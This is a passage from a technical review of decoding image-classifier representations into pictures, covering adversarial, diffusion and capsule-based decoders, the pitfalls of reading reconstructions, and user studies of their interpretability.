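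Switching to absolute error helps only a little. According to *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020), this loss favours the median of the possible values over their mean. If a pixel is white in 60% of the possible images and black in the rest, the median is white, but if the split is even, every shade from black to white gives the same average error. The decoder also still chooses each pixel's value separately, so neighbouring pixels may not belong to the same version of the image.

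A poor picture can therefore have a low pixel error. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* gives the example of zebra stripes. Shifting the stripes by one stripe's width puts them twice as far from the original as a plain grey image, although most people would prefer the shifted stripes. Averaging is only one cause of blur, so the reference autoencoder is still needed.

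The average can also contain detail that the representation lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to predict colour photographs from HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each small cell of a picture. They computed HOG from greyscale versions of the photographs, so it contained no colour. The decoder often gave sky, sea, grass and trees the right colours, but it left some other areas grey, for example on people, and occasionally got the colour wrong. Green grass in a reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the representation contains green. The recoloured apple is a stronger test, because a decoder that filled in the usual colour of apples would not have produced a blue one.

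### An adversarial decoder for the logits

To produce a sharp picture, the decoder has to pick one of the possible images rather than average them. Adversarial training encourages this by adding a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the decoder's pictures from real photographs. The decoder, usually called a generator in this setting, learns to produce pictures that the discriminator scores as real. A blurred average scores badly because it doesn't look like a real photograph.

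In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox combined this adversarial loss with pixel error and a third loss, which compares the features that another network, the comparator, computes for the original and the reconstruction. In autoencoders, the combination preserved more texture than squared error alone, but it also introduced errors that depended on the comparator. With AlexNet as the comparator, the petals of a flower and the sails of a ship came out damaged. With a comparator that had learned to ignore colour changes, the reconstructions did not preserve exact colours. Someone using such a decoder to explain a classifier might wrongly attribute either error to the classifier.

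Teterwak and colleagues (2021) dropped both the pixel error and the comparator. Their generator $G(z, \epsilon)$ takes the logits $z$ of a frozen ImageNet classifier and a vector $\epsilon$ of 120 random numbers, and outputs a 64 by 64 pixel image. The logits affect every stage of the generator, because two small networks use $z$ to compute how much to scale and shift each channel at each normalisation step.

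The discriminator receives an image $\bar{x}$, real or generated, together with the logits, and computes the score

$$D(\bar{x}, z) = w_1^\top \Psi(\bar{x}) + (W_2 z)^\top \Psi(\bar{x})$$

$\Psi$ is a deep network that turns the image into a list of features, and $w_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The first term depends only on the image and is higher when the image looks natural. The second also depends on the logits and is high when the image matches them. The discriminator learns to score real photographs, paired with their own logits, above 1 and generated images below −1, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its images.

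Without the second term, the generator could output any attractive photograph, regardless of the logits. But the second term is a learned estimate, because the frozen classifier never processes the generated pictures during training. Instead, the discriminator learns from examples which images go with which logits. Training therefore doesn't push the generator to reproduce details that the discriminator hasn't learned to check.

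### What people preferred, and what the logits leave open

Four people compared the results with the originals. In each of three tasks they saw 64 images, each with two reconstructions, and chose the one closer to the original:

| Comparison | Preferred | Other |
|---|---|---|
| New decoder against the 2016 method, same classifier | New decoder, 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet against standard ResNet, new decoder for both | Adversarially trained, 76.5% | 23.5% |
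| Standard ResNet against Inception, new decoder for both | ResNet, 52.7% | 47.3% |

"Adversarial" has a different meaning in the second row. It describes a classifier trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which makes it harder to mislead.

For the first comparison, which is between decoders, Teterwak and colleagues retrained the 2016 method on the logits of the same modern classifier, so differences in the logits can't explain its poorer pictures. The older method still scored slightly better on LPIPS, an automatic measure that compares two images by the features a neural network computes for them (0.309 against 0.314, where lower is better). Decoders tend to score better on measures they were trained on, and Teterwak and colleagues explain that the older method trains on a loss very similar to LPIPS.

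The second comparison keeps the decoder design the same and changes the classifier. Earlier researchers had obtained better pictures from adversarially trained classifiers by searching for a matching image, but such a search follows the classifier's gradients, so better gradients could have explained the improvement. A trained generator does not use these gradients, so its better pictures from these classifiers suggest that the logits themselves hold more detail about the particular image. The third result, 52.7%, is inconclusive. If everyone judged every image, it means 135 choices out of 256, which could easily happen by chance.

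The reconstructions preserved colours and textures better than the number of objects. For instance, a scene with several hockey players could come back with a different number of them. The standard ResNet and Inception also differed in a way that hardly showed in the vote. With the same decoder design, pictures from Inception's logits often looked more like photographs, but they were more stereotyped and further from the original. In one of them, a red T-shirt turned purple and had a new design.

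Varying the random vector $\epsilon$ shows which details the logits don't determine. With the logits fixed, each new $\epsilon$ produces another image that is equally plausible under the generator. Teterwak and colleagues found that these images differed mostly in small changes of shape, pose, size and position. For example, a dog's body was sometimes to the left of its face and sometimes to the right. Horizontal mirror images were frequent, but the generator did not turn pictures upside down. The images varied more for the standard classifier than for the adversarially trained one. By contrast, adding noise to the logits changed the content of the image.

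Variation between samples is better evidence of what the logits specify than stability is. If the dog changes sides while the logits stay fixed, the generator evidently isn't getting the side from them. If the grass stays green in every sample, the logits may specify green, or the generator may always make grass green. Adversarial training is also known to produce generators that cover only part of the possible images, which would make the logits seem more specific than they are. Teterwak and colleagues warn that resampling can miss subtle variations that the discriminator never learned to detect.

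### Steering a frozen diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Training one from scratch takes a lot of computation, so *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adapts an existing model, MiniSD, to respond to a classifier's features. MiniSD is a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion that produces 256-by-256-pixel images. Its weights and the classifier's both stay frozen.

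The features come from the last layer that still has a spatial grid. In ResNet50, this layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. FeatInv first interpolates the grid to 32 by 32. A small convolutional network then converts the 2,048 numbers at each position to 320, the format MiniSD uses internally.

The result enters a ControlNet, an add-on for steering diffusion models. It consists of trainable copies of MiniSD's blocks, whose outputs are added to those of the frozen originals. The connecting layers start at zero, so the system initially behaves exactly like MiniSD. The ControlNet then learns the usual diffusion task of predicting the noise in a noisy photograph, with the photograph's feature map as a guide. Every image has the same text prompt, "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image".

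Training the ControlNet for each classifier took three passes through ImageNet, or 45 to 60 hours on two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors. A different classifier or layer needs a new ControlNet. Generating 10,000 images at 50 steps each took about 12 hours on one processor, or roughly four seconds per image.

To test whether the spatial layout matters, Neukirch and colleagues trained a second set of decoders on pooled features. Pooling averages the grid over all its positions and leaves one vector for the whole image. They copied this vector to every position, so that the rest of the system could stay the same. They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and where lower is better:

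| Classifier | FID, full grid | FID, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12.32 | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.14 | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | 11.56 | 36.21 |

The pooled decoders often produced the right kind of object in the wrong arrangement, and the classifiers' predictions agreed with their pictures much less often. The pooled decoders also depended more on the text prompt. The guidance scale sets the prompt's influence, and the best FID came at a scale of 1.75 for the full grid and 8 for pooled features. Without strong guidance, the pooled decoders didn't produce natural-looking images. MiniSD reaches an FID of about 29 from the class name alone, and pooled features barely improved on that, if at all.

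These results suggest that decoding the full grid gives more accurate pictures, but they don't show that the classifier depends on the grid's layout. All three classifiers pool the grid by averaging over its positions before computing their logits, so rearranging the positions wouldn't change the decision. When FeatInv puts a bird in the correct corner, it shows that the last grid still contains the bird's position, which pooling then discards. Someone who wants to see only the information that reaches the decision has to decode the pooled vector or the logits and accept less accurate pictures.

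### The same decoder, blurred and sharp

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, start the generation closer to its goal. From the features $f$, a first network predicts the average $\mu(f)$ of the matching images and the way they spread around it. It works in the compressed space of an image autoencoder, where each image is a small grid of numbers. A starting point is then

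$$z_0 = \mu(f) + A\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and the matrix $A$, also predicted from the features, gives this noise the right size and pattern at each position. A second network, built on Stable Diffusion, moves $z_0$ step by step towards the compressed form of one particular image. It receives the features at every step. If it received them only through the starting point, it would have to produce a natural image, but not necessarily one with these features.

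In a single step, this decoder lands close to the average of the matching images. With more steps it commits to one of them. The results for ConvNeXt therefore show blur and sharpness in the same trained system, with FeatInv for comparison:

| Decoder | Network evaluations | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow decoder | 1 | 21.87 | 0.421 | 50.75 |
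| Flow decoder | 5 | 21.63 | 0.216 | 7.04 |
| Flow decoder | 20 | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 |
| FeatInv | 20 | 15.17 | 0.346 | 8.74 |

PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels. It falls as the pictures become sharper, because when a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, guessing grey gives a smaller squared error on average than choosing either one. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) analyses the general conflict between realism and accuracy. The estimate with the least squared error need not resemble any real image, so making it more realistic reduces its accuracy.

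FeatInv's pixels are the least accurate, with a squared error roughly three and a half times that of the flow decoder at 20 evaluations. Yet on all five networks in the test it has the best score on MUSIQ, which measures image quality without comparing the image to the original. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FeatInv, because Perera and colleagues used their own reimplementation and trained every method on only 68,410 images. They averaged each score over five samples per image, so the scores aren't inflated by picking the best sample.

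They want pictures that people can view and other vision models can analyse, so plausible invented detail is welcome. Invented detail is a liability when explaining a classifier, and the decoder adds more of it when the features contain less detail. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features heavily and retrained the decoder on them. The pictures became much less accurate, with PSNR dropping from 20.78 to 16.78, but they still looked like photographs, and their FID of 10.28 was far better than that of the blurred average from intact features.

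The spread that the first network predicts could also be useful for explanation. It maps where the features leave the image uncertain, and one could show this map beside the picture. But any error in the predicted average enlarges the spread, so a region may seem uncertain only because the decoder is poor.

### Separating the decoder's detail from the classifier's

Every trained decoder adds some knowledge of images, as Shu also argues, but this is easier to notice in some decoders than in others. A squared-error decoder may colour the grass green, but it leaves a grey or blurred patch where the detail is uncertain. An adversarial decoder fills that patch with definite detail, and nothing in the image shows that this detail is a guess. A diffusion decoder does the same, and it can also draw on all the images its base model was trained on, most of which the classifier never processed.

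The decoder's guesses are hard to spot in small details. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) examines RAE and RAEv2, two current decoders for the features of vision encoders, and finds that both alter lettering and the structure of faces. RAEv2 is clearly more accurate, with a PSNR of 24.2 on 5,000 new images, compared with 18.2 for RAE. Even so, if RAEv2 produces a sharp but wrong letter, a reader could mistake the decoder's error for the encoder's.

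A decoder can also generate a plausible picture whose features are further from the target than those of an existing photograph. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, tested RCDM, an earlier diffusion decoder trained on pooled ResNet-50 features. Its pictures were plausible, but their features lay at an average squared distance of 277 from the target, compared with 71 for the nearest real photograph in the image collections.

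Shirahama and colleagues proposed a decoder that needs no training. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image, ResNet-50 computes the estimate's features, and the gradient of their squared distance to the target features guides the next step closer to the target. This reduced the average distance to 8.6, but it took about two and a half hours per image, and human judges found no recognisable main object in 17% of their ratings. With another encoder, the method produced an image of a wolf with broken anatomy, although the image's features were close to the target. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that this encoder's features may depend little on anatomy. The gradient may instead have matched the features through adversarial changes to the image, since adversarial examples are also usually made with gradients.

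The clearest warning comes from attempts to reconstruct what people see from their brain activity. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two methods that translate brain scans into features and pass these to a diffusion model. When volunteers had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures of something else. An older method without a diffusion model recovered the shapes faithfully, so the scans did contain information about them, although this method also used different features. Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled the brain data to remove any link to the images. They still obtained convincing results when they generated five pictures for each image and kept the best, as one of the original studies had done.

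Checking whether a reconstruction looks realistic can't expose such failures. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that the diffusion model makes genuine and spurious reconstructions equally realistic. A better test is to compare the reconstruction with one made from an uninformative signal. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a control of this kind for brain decoding, which replaces the signal with another from the same category, though they have not yet validated the measure they build on it. For a classifier, one could decode the representations of two photographs of the same class, using the same random noise for both. If a zebra's background appears in both reconstructions but in only one of the photographs, the decoder probably supplied it.

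## Reading a reconstruction made with the label unchanged

The simplest use of a trained decoder is to decode the classifier's representation unchanged. The reader then compares the result with the input and with the reference autoencoder's copy.

### Sorting the differences

The reader first sets aside any details that are also wrong in the reference copy, then looks for each remaining detail in the reconstruction. The examples come from Schneider and Vlachos.

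| In the reference copy | In the reconstruction | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Kept | The overall shape of most clothes |
| Present | Replaced by a commoner form | Simplified towards a typical example | A pale lion with stronger colours |
| Present | Missing or blurred | Lost | The grey tones of handbags |
| Missing or altered | Anything | Possibly caused by the decoder | The fine texture of handbags |

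A detail in the reconstruction counts as kept only if the decoder could not have guessed it. A decoder trained on photographs, for example, can easily guess blue sky above a tree. A lost detail may still have influenced the decision, because although later layers can't use it, an earlier layer may already have done so. Schneider and Vlachos nevertheless treat omitted details as irrelevant. In a digit classifier, the last layer holds only ten scores, so most of what distinguishes one handwritten 9 from another is gone by then, even though the strokes determined those scores.

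Schneider and Vlachos also print the difference between the two decoded pictures, in red where the reference copy is brighter and in green where the reconstruction is brighter. This difference does not measure relevance, although the result looks like a saliency map. Suppose a classifier ignores the shade of handbags, so the decoder draws every bag in mid-grey, 0.5 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). If the reference copy shows a dark bag at 0.1, the difference is −0.4 and the bag appears green. A light bag at 0.9 gives +0.4 and appears red, while a mid-grey bag gives zero and stays blank, even though the classifier has ignored the shade of all three. A stroke that separates a 9 from a 7 also gives zero if both pictures reproduce it well, however much the decision depends on it.

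### The 9 that became a 7

In the reconstructions of the 9 misread by a ResNet trained on MNIST, the gap in the loop appears at the third-to-last layer and then widens, and the reconstruction from the last layer shows a 7. Traces of the heavy dot are still visible when the gap first appears. The reference copies are accurate until the last layer, where the copy of this 9 also differs visibly from the input. The decoder may therefore have caused part of the distortion in the last reconstruction, but it is less likely to have caused the earlier gap.

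Correctly labelled digits help to show which changes matter. A 5 and a 6 also turned into more typical versions of themselves at the last layer, but their earlier reconstructions were highly accurate. Unlike them, the 9 started to change two layers before the end.

The widening gap could mean that the network gradually loses the stroke that closes the loop, or it could be a result of averaging. If a layer gives nearly the same representation to this 9 and to some 7s, a decoder trained with squared error returns a mixture of them. The strokes that both digits share stay bright, while the closing stroke fades. If 40% of the matching images are 7s, that stroke keeps about 60% of its brightness. The widening gap would then mean that the layer separates 9s from 7s less and less clearly, not that it represents a digit with an open loop. A faint stroke across the gap would suggest averaging, while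 a clean gap would suggest that the shape changed. Neither explanation shows that the dot caused the error. Testing that would require removing the dot and running the classifier again.

Errors can appear at different depths. In Schneider and Vlachos's 2020 experiments, the reconstruction of the misclassified sandal already looked like a sneaker at the third-to-last layer, but the reconstruction of a misclassified bag showed signs of a T-shirt only at a later layer, where stumps of sleeves appeared.

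### The palm tree and the girl

Reconstructions of colour photographs are harder to interpret. Schneider and Vlachos reconstructed a photograph of a palm tree on a beach from layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The branches point upwards in the photograph, but in the reconstructions from the third-to-last and second-to-last layers they droop, as they do on a typical palm. In the reconstruction from the last layer, the sand and a strip of sea turn into greenery, while the sky stays blue. They take this as a hint that the sand and sea did not move the classifier towards a beach scene.

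The green ground suggests that the 100 scores did not specify sand, at least in a form this decoder could use. The blue sky is weaker evidence about what the scores contain, because the decoder could have produced it without information about the sky's colour. To test this, one could recolour the sky in the photograph and decode again, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with their apple. Decoding a VGG network gave different ground and a different treetop, but again a blue sky. Since the reference copies for the two architectures looked alike, the differences in the ground and treetop probably come from the classifiers.

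In the reconstructions of a photograph of a Black girl, her fluffy hair changes between the fourth-to-last and third-to-last layers to a style that is more common in the training data. Her skin becomes lighter one layer later. The last reconstruction shows a white woman, and the classifier gets the label wrong. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not use less common features, such as fluffy hair, to identify the person.

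When the reconstruction of a Black girl looks like a white woman, the change in skin colour may come from the decoder rather than the classifier. The decoder learned from a similar set of pictures, and squared error pulls every uncertain feature towards the majority. *Phantom Evidence* describes a related effect in brain decoding, where predictions shrink towards the training data and the image generator fills in the details. The change in skin colour may also have nothing to do with the wrong label, since skin colour doesn't distinguish girls from women. Comparing the classifier's error rates across skin colours would show whether it makes more errors for people with darker skin, and requires no decoder.

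A second decoder, trained on different images, can help show whether a feature of the reconstruction comes from the classifier or from the decoder's training data. In *Perception Visualization*, Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022) trained one decoder on the classifier's own training set and another on 8,000 ImageNet photographs. In their examples, the shapes that explained the errors, such as a dog or a television screen, appeared in both reconstructions. However, two collections of everyday photographs can share the same imbalances, so in the girl's case the second decoder would need training pictures with a balanced range of skin colours and hair types.

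### Following an adversarial example through the layers

Adversarial examples let researchers cause errors deliberately and look for the layer where those errors arise. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) decoded such images from every convolutional and fully connected layer of a small MNIST network. They did the same for a VGG16 network that classifies faces as male or female, but grouped its convolutional layers into blocks.

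Each layer or block had its own generator, trained to produce pictures that a discriminator would classify as real and that the classifier would give the same label as the original input. Because pixel errors carried no penalty, the generator could drop anything that did not affect the label. In one series of pictures, a woman's hat gradually turned into hair. In another, a microphone disappeared and the generator filled in the part of the man's face behind it.

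The attacked images changed gradually from layer to layer. A 0 became a 6 with most of the 0's outline intact, and a 7 bent into a 3. In the faces, the eyes, nose and mouth tended to change in the shallower layers, and the hair and background in the deeper ones.

To measure where the decision turns, Zheng and colleagues fed the generated digits back into the classifier and compared its answers with the true labels. They call the drop in accuracy from one layer to the next the layer's vulnerability. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracy on the pictures decoded from each layer:

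| Training of the MNIST network | Conv 1 | Conv 2 | Conv 3 | Conv 4 | FC 1 | FC 2 | FC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.6% | 26.3% | 21.6% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 95.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 92.6% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

In the standard network, the first layer accounts for a loss of 47 points and the second for another 26. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the layers that discard the most information are the most vulnerable, for example through max pooling, which keeps only the largest of four neighbouring numbers. When they used average pooling instead and retrained the network adversarially, its accuracy under this attack rose from 89.3% to 91.6%. This fits their explanation, but the gain is small.

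Oddly, a single layer of filters already accounts for almost half of the errors. Another possible explanation is that the generator draws the wrong digit from a representation that still contains the right one. The generator is also a deep network, and attacks on one network often work on others. The vulnerability measure also doesn't subtract the errors that the generator would make on clean images.

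Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, got a very different result with a simpler tool. They trained a linear probe on each layer of a ResNet152 and gave the network attacked CIFAR-10 images. The probes' accuracy dropped only slightly until the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in those layers. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) locates the change elsewhere in another network, using t-SNE, which arranges representations on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. Clean and attacked images began to separate noticeably at one intermediate convolutional layer and hardly overlapped at the last layer.

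These results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks and attacks differ. But a linear probe that can still identify the original class at some layer is stronger evidence than a generated image of the wrong class. The probe shows that the information is certainly there, while the image could mean either that the information is gone or that the generator failed to recover it. A probe is therefore worth running before concluding from a decoded image that the decision has changed.

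### Decoding a few neurons at a time

When Schneider and Vlachos decoded only about 2% of a layer's neurons, some clothes came back as prototypes and others as faint overlays. To see when each result appears, write $s$ for the values of the chosen neurons and split the squared-error average by class $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid s] = \sum_c P(c \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid s, c]$$

If the neurons clearly indicate one class, a single term dominates and the picture shows a typical member of that class. If they respond equally weakly to sneakers and trousers, each class may have a probability of one half, and the decoder draws both at half brightness. The overlay shows which classes these neurons can't separate, but the classifier may still separate them easily using the other 98% of the layer.

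Schneider and Vlachos also made reconstructions from a gradually larger group of neurons. From one neuron, a viewer could only guess the class, but the pictures improved steadily as the group grew. A good picture still doesn't show whether a few neurons supplied most of the information or many each supplied a little.

More recently, researchers have looked for units more meaningful than single neurons. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They strengthened or weakened one feature, decoded the result, and compared the image with an unedited reconstruction. Since the same decoder produced both images, its distortions largely cancel out. For example, the images that activated one feature most strongly showed birds with pale tails,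 so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, its pose, or flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white, which suggested that it represented colour.

To test whether these pictures are useful, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. For features of the image encoder DINOv3 on NABirds, a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 73.0% when the model was given examples with high and low activation. Adding the edited reconstructions raised it to 74.8%. The reconstructions improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. The edits were also imprecise, and editing a single feature of the image patches moved its measured response in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

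### Can people read these pictures?

Schneider and Vlachos recruited 59 people online, 49 of whom said they did not know what deep learning was. Each person saw five pictures drawn from 100 Fashion-MNIST images, each paired with its reconstruction from VGG's second-to-last layer, and described what the AI had kept and what it had changed.

Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, 40% a specific feature, 29% colour or grey tone, and 24% pattern or texture. When people mentioned shape, they said in over 90% of cases that it had been preserved. One participant noticed that a sweater had lost its patterns and zip and now looked like a shirt. Another could not identify the original but easily recognised a dress in the reconstruction.

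Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers valid, but an answer only had to describe clearly visible differences, which is a low bar. The instructions named shape, texture and grey tone, which may have primed participants to mention them. The images were simple, and Schneider and Vlachos left out the reference copies because these looked much like the originals. Participants therefore never had to separate the decoder's distortions from the classifier's, which is the hardest part of reading a reconstruction. They also never had to predict the classifier's answer, and someone can notice a missing zip without knowing whether the network will label the picture "shirt".

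A stricter test measures simulatability, which *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) defines as how often people choose the class that the model predicts, whether or not the model is right. Giulivi and colleagues ran such a test on a ResNet-50 classifier for everyday photographs. Their explanation combines a reconstruction $y$ with a Grad-CAM map $m$, scaled from 0 to 1, into a new picture:

$$p = (1-m) + m\,y$$

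Where the map is 1, the picture shows the reconstruction, and where it is 0, the picture is white. A group of 40 people saw these pictures next to the inputs, while another 58 saw ordinary Grad-CAM explanations. Both groups answered the same 30 questions by choosing from four classes and "I just can't tell". Nobody told them which images the classifier had got wrong. The table shows how often they identified its prediction:

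| Explanation | Classifier wrong (14 images) | Classifier right (16 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Perception Visualization | 35.0% | 75.5% |

Random guessing among the four classes would give 25%. The Grad-CAM group did much worse than that on the classifier's errors, probably because most people named an object that was really in the photograph. The other group reached 35%, so the blurry reconstructions must have done more than make people guess more often. If random guesses explained the whole drop from 95.9% to 75.5%, they would make up about 29% of the answers, and accuracy on the classifier's errors would rise only to about 13%.

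People were worse at predicting the classifier's correct answers with reconstructions than with Grad-CAM. At these rates, reconstructions would lead to better predictions overall only if the classifier were wrong on more than 43% of images. For a classifier that is wrong on 10%, people would predict about 71% of its answers with reconstructions and 87% with Grad-CAM. Giulivi and colleagues recommend showing both, except when the aim is to examine known errors. More people abandoned the survey with reconstructions, perhaps because of the poor picture quality, so those who finished it may have been unusually patient. Most participants were probably familiar with AI, because the invitations went to graduate students in subjects related to machine learning.

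Participants saw an explanation of the same image they were judging, so they could succeed by recognising the predicted object in the reconstruction, without learning anything general about the classifier. *VisionLogic* (2025) avoided this by having people first study images with explanations and predictions, then predict the model's answers for new images without explanations. A control group never saw explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the quality of the explanations. Its participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify time series, using heat maps that overlapped the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A similar test for decoders could replace some reconstructions with those of other images from the same class. If people predicted the classifier equally well from the replacements, the details specific to each image would not have helped them.

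## Reconstructing the input under a different label

The reconstructions of the misread 9 suggest how the classifier arrived at a 7, but not what it associates with a 9. To find out, one needs a label-changed reconstruction, which the decoders described so far can't produce because they receive only the representation. A decoder that also receives a class $c$ computes $D(\Phi(x), c)$, and one can then compare its picture for the target class $t$ with its picture for the class $\hat{y}$ that the classifier chose:

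$$\Delta = D(\Phi(x), t) - D(\Phi(x), \hat{y})$$

Many of the decoder's distortions cancel out, as in the feature edits of Gu and colleagues. What the remaining difference means depends on where the class information enters. Researchers have used class information to select part of the representation, to control what a generator changes, to restrict the features a decoder can use, and to guide a diffusion model that is itself the classifier.

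### A slot for each class

A capsule network reserves a separate group of numbers, called a capsule, for each class. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built one for MNIST whose last layer has ten such slots of 16 numbers each. The direction of a slot's vector describes how the digit is drawn, for instance its width or slant, and the length of the vector is the digit's score. The network picks the digit with the longest vector. To keep every length below 1, it computes a total input $s_c$ for each slot and shrinks it:

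$$v_c = \frac{\|s_c\|^2}{1+\|s_c\|^2}\,\frac{s_c}{\|s_c\|}$$

A total input of length 3 gives a vector of length 0.9, and one of length 1/3 gives a vector of length 0.1. The training loss uses these two output lengths as thresholds. It penalizes a digit's slot if the digit is in the image and the slot's vector is shorter than 0.9, or if the digit is absent and the vector is longer than 0.1.

The decoder has three fully connected layers and takes all 160 numbers as input, but Sabour and colleagues set 144 of them to zero before decoding, leaving only the 16 that belong to one class. During training, they keep the numbers for the true class. After training, keeping the numbers for a different class reconstructs the input under that class's label.

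The image and the classifier's 160 numbers stay fixed. What changes is which 16 of them reach the decoder, and also which weights process them. With only slot $c$ open, the 512 units of the decoder's first layer compute

$$W_c v_c + b$$

before their activation function, where $W_c$ is the block of 8,192 weights attached to that slot and $b$ is the same for every class. The two pictures therefore show two descriptions that the classifier computed separately, each drawn with its own weights. They do not show one description drawn in two ways. Hu and Liu (2022), in *β-CapsNet*, point out that nothing guarantees that the same position in two slots controls the same feature of style. A number that makes a 5 thicker might make a 3 lean.

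Sabour and colleagues show a 5 that their network labelled as a 3. The decoder reconstructs a 5 from the slot for 5 and a 3 from the slot for 3. They take the two reconstructions as an explanation of how the network confuses the digits in this image. This is a single example, but the inference is reasonable because the decoder can only produce a recognisable digit from a slot if the classifier has put something in it.

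Sabour and colleagues train the classifier and decoder together, adding the decoder's squared error, multiplied by 0.0005, to the classification loss. With their usual three rounds of routing, the procedure that passes information between capsules, this reduced the test error from 0.35% to 0.25%. The slots thus contain information partly because it helps the decoder reconstruct the input, and explaining an existing classifier this way would require retraining it.

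The slots don't require capsules. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) describes two ordinary convolutional networks that differ only in whether the decoder's input is masked by class. Their test errors were nearly equal: 0.7% with masking and 0.6% without on MNIST, 9.5% and 9.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and 9.3% and 9.5% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021) reports that class-specific reconstruction and the shrinking step also help ordinary networks learn meaningful features, but that routing is harmful.

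### Opening the slot of an absent digit

To test the slots on harder images, Sabour and colleagues laid one MNIST digit over another of a different class. They shifted each digit by up to four pixels, and the boxes around the two digits overlapped by 80% on average. During training, the decoder drew the two digits one at a time, each from its own slot. The capsule network's test error was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network with more than twice as many parameters.

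The decoder separated the digits by decoding the two longest slots one after the other, and it could assign a pixel to both digits where they crossed. In two of the examples, the network labelled one digit wrongly, an 8 as a 7 in one image and a 9 as a 0 in the other. Sabour and colleagues decoded these images from both the true labels and the predicted ones.

Sabour and colleagues also opened slots for digits that were neither in the image nor predicted. When the image showed a 5 and a 0, the slot for 7 did not produce a 7. When it showed an 8 and a 1, the slot for 0 did not produce a 0, although a loop of the 8 would have fitted one. They conclude that the network doesn't simply find the best fit for every digit, and they attribute this to routing. Each capsule in the layer below divides its output among the ten digits in shares that add up to 1, so the share that goes to the 8 is not available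 to the 0.

A simpler reason these pictures fail is that training pushes the slots of absent digits below a length of 0.1. When $v_c$ is that short, $W_c v_c$ is close to zero, and the decoder's output depends almost entirely on $b$, which carries no class information. The missing 0 therefore adds little information beyond the low score for 0. The decoder also never learned to draw from such short vectors, because in training it received only the slots of digits that were present. The result still shows that opening a slot isn't enough to make the decoder draw that digit, so a digit that does appear depends at least partly on the classifier.

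Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017), in *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, reconstructed correctly and incorrectly classified images from each class's slot in turn. When the network was right and very confident, the slots of the other classes gave nothing recognisable. For most errors, the slot of the correct class gave a meaningful picture. These errors included a digit that looked like both a 5 and a 3, and a shirt that the network had labelled "T-shirt/top". Nair et al. judged the misclassified images to be ambiguous to people as well.

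This suggests that the slots could be used to sort errors. If the correct class's slot still gives a good picture, the classifier detected evidence for that class but scored another slightly higher. If the slot is empty, the evidence was lost earlier. Nair and colleagues give examples but don't count how many errors are of each kind. Their digit examples come from a set of images they had rotated, sheared and enlarged, of which the network classified only 42.75% correctly. In a December 2020 note, they add that the code they built on differs from the original design.

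The reconstructions also get worse quickly on harder data. In the same study, they were good for MNIST and, apart from fine details, for Fashion-MNIST, but house numbers came out mostly grey. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, only horses were recognisable, probably because photographs of horses tend to share a viewpoint.

### A generator that receives the target label

An existing classifier has no slots to open, but one can give the target label to the decoder directly. Oh, Yoon and Suk (2020), in *Born Identity Network*, use the frozen feature layers of a trained classifier as the encoder. The target label, a list with a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, is copied to every position of the feature grids at several depths. A generator reads the combined grids and outputs a map of changes $M_{x,t}$, which is then added to the input:

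$$\tilde{x} = x + M_{x,t}$$

The image and its features stay fixed, and only the label changes. The map shows what to add and remove so that the classifier outputs $t$. To turn a 3 into an 8, for example, the map keeps the existing strokes and adds new ones that close the loops. Since $\tilde{x}$ is the original image plus the map, its detail comes from $x$, and a sharp result is not evidence that the classifier kept that detail.

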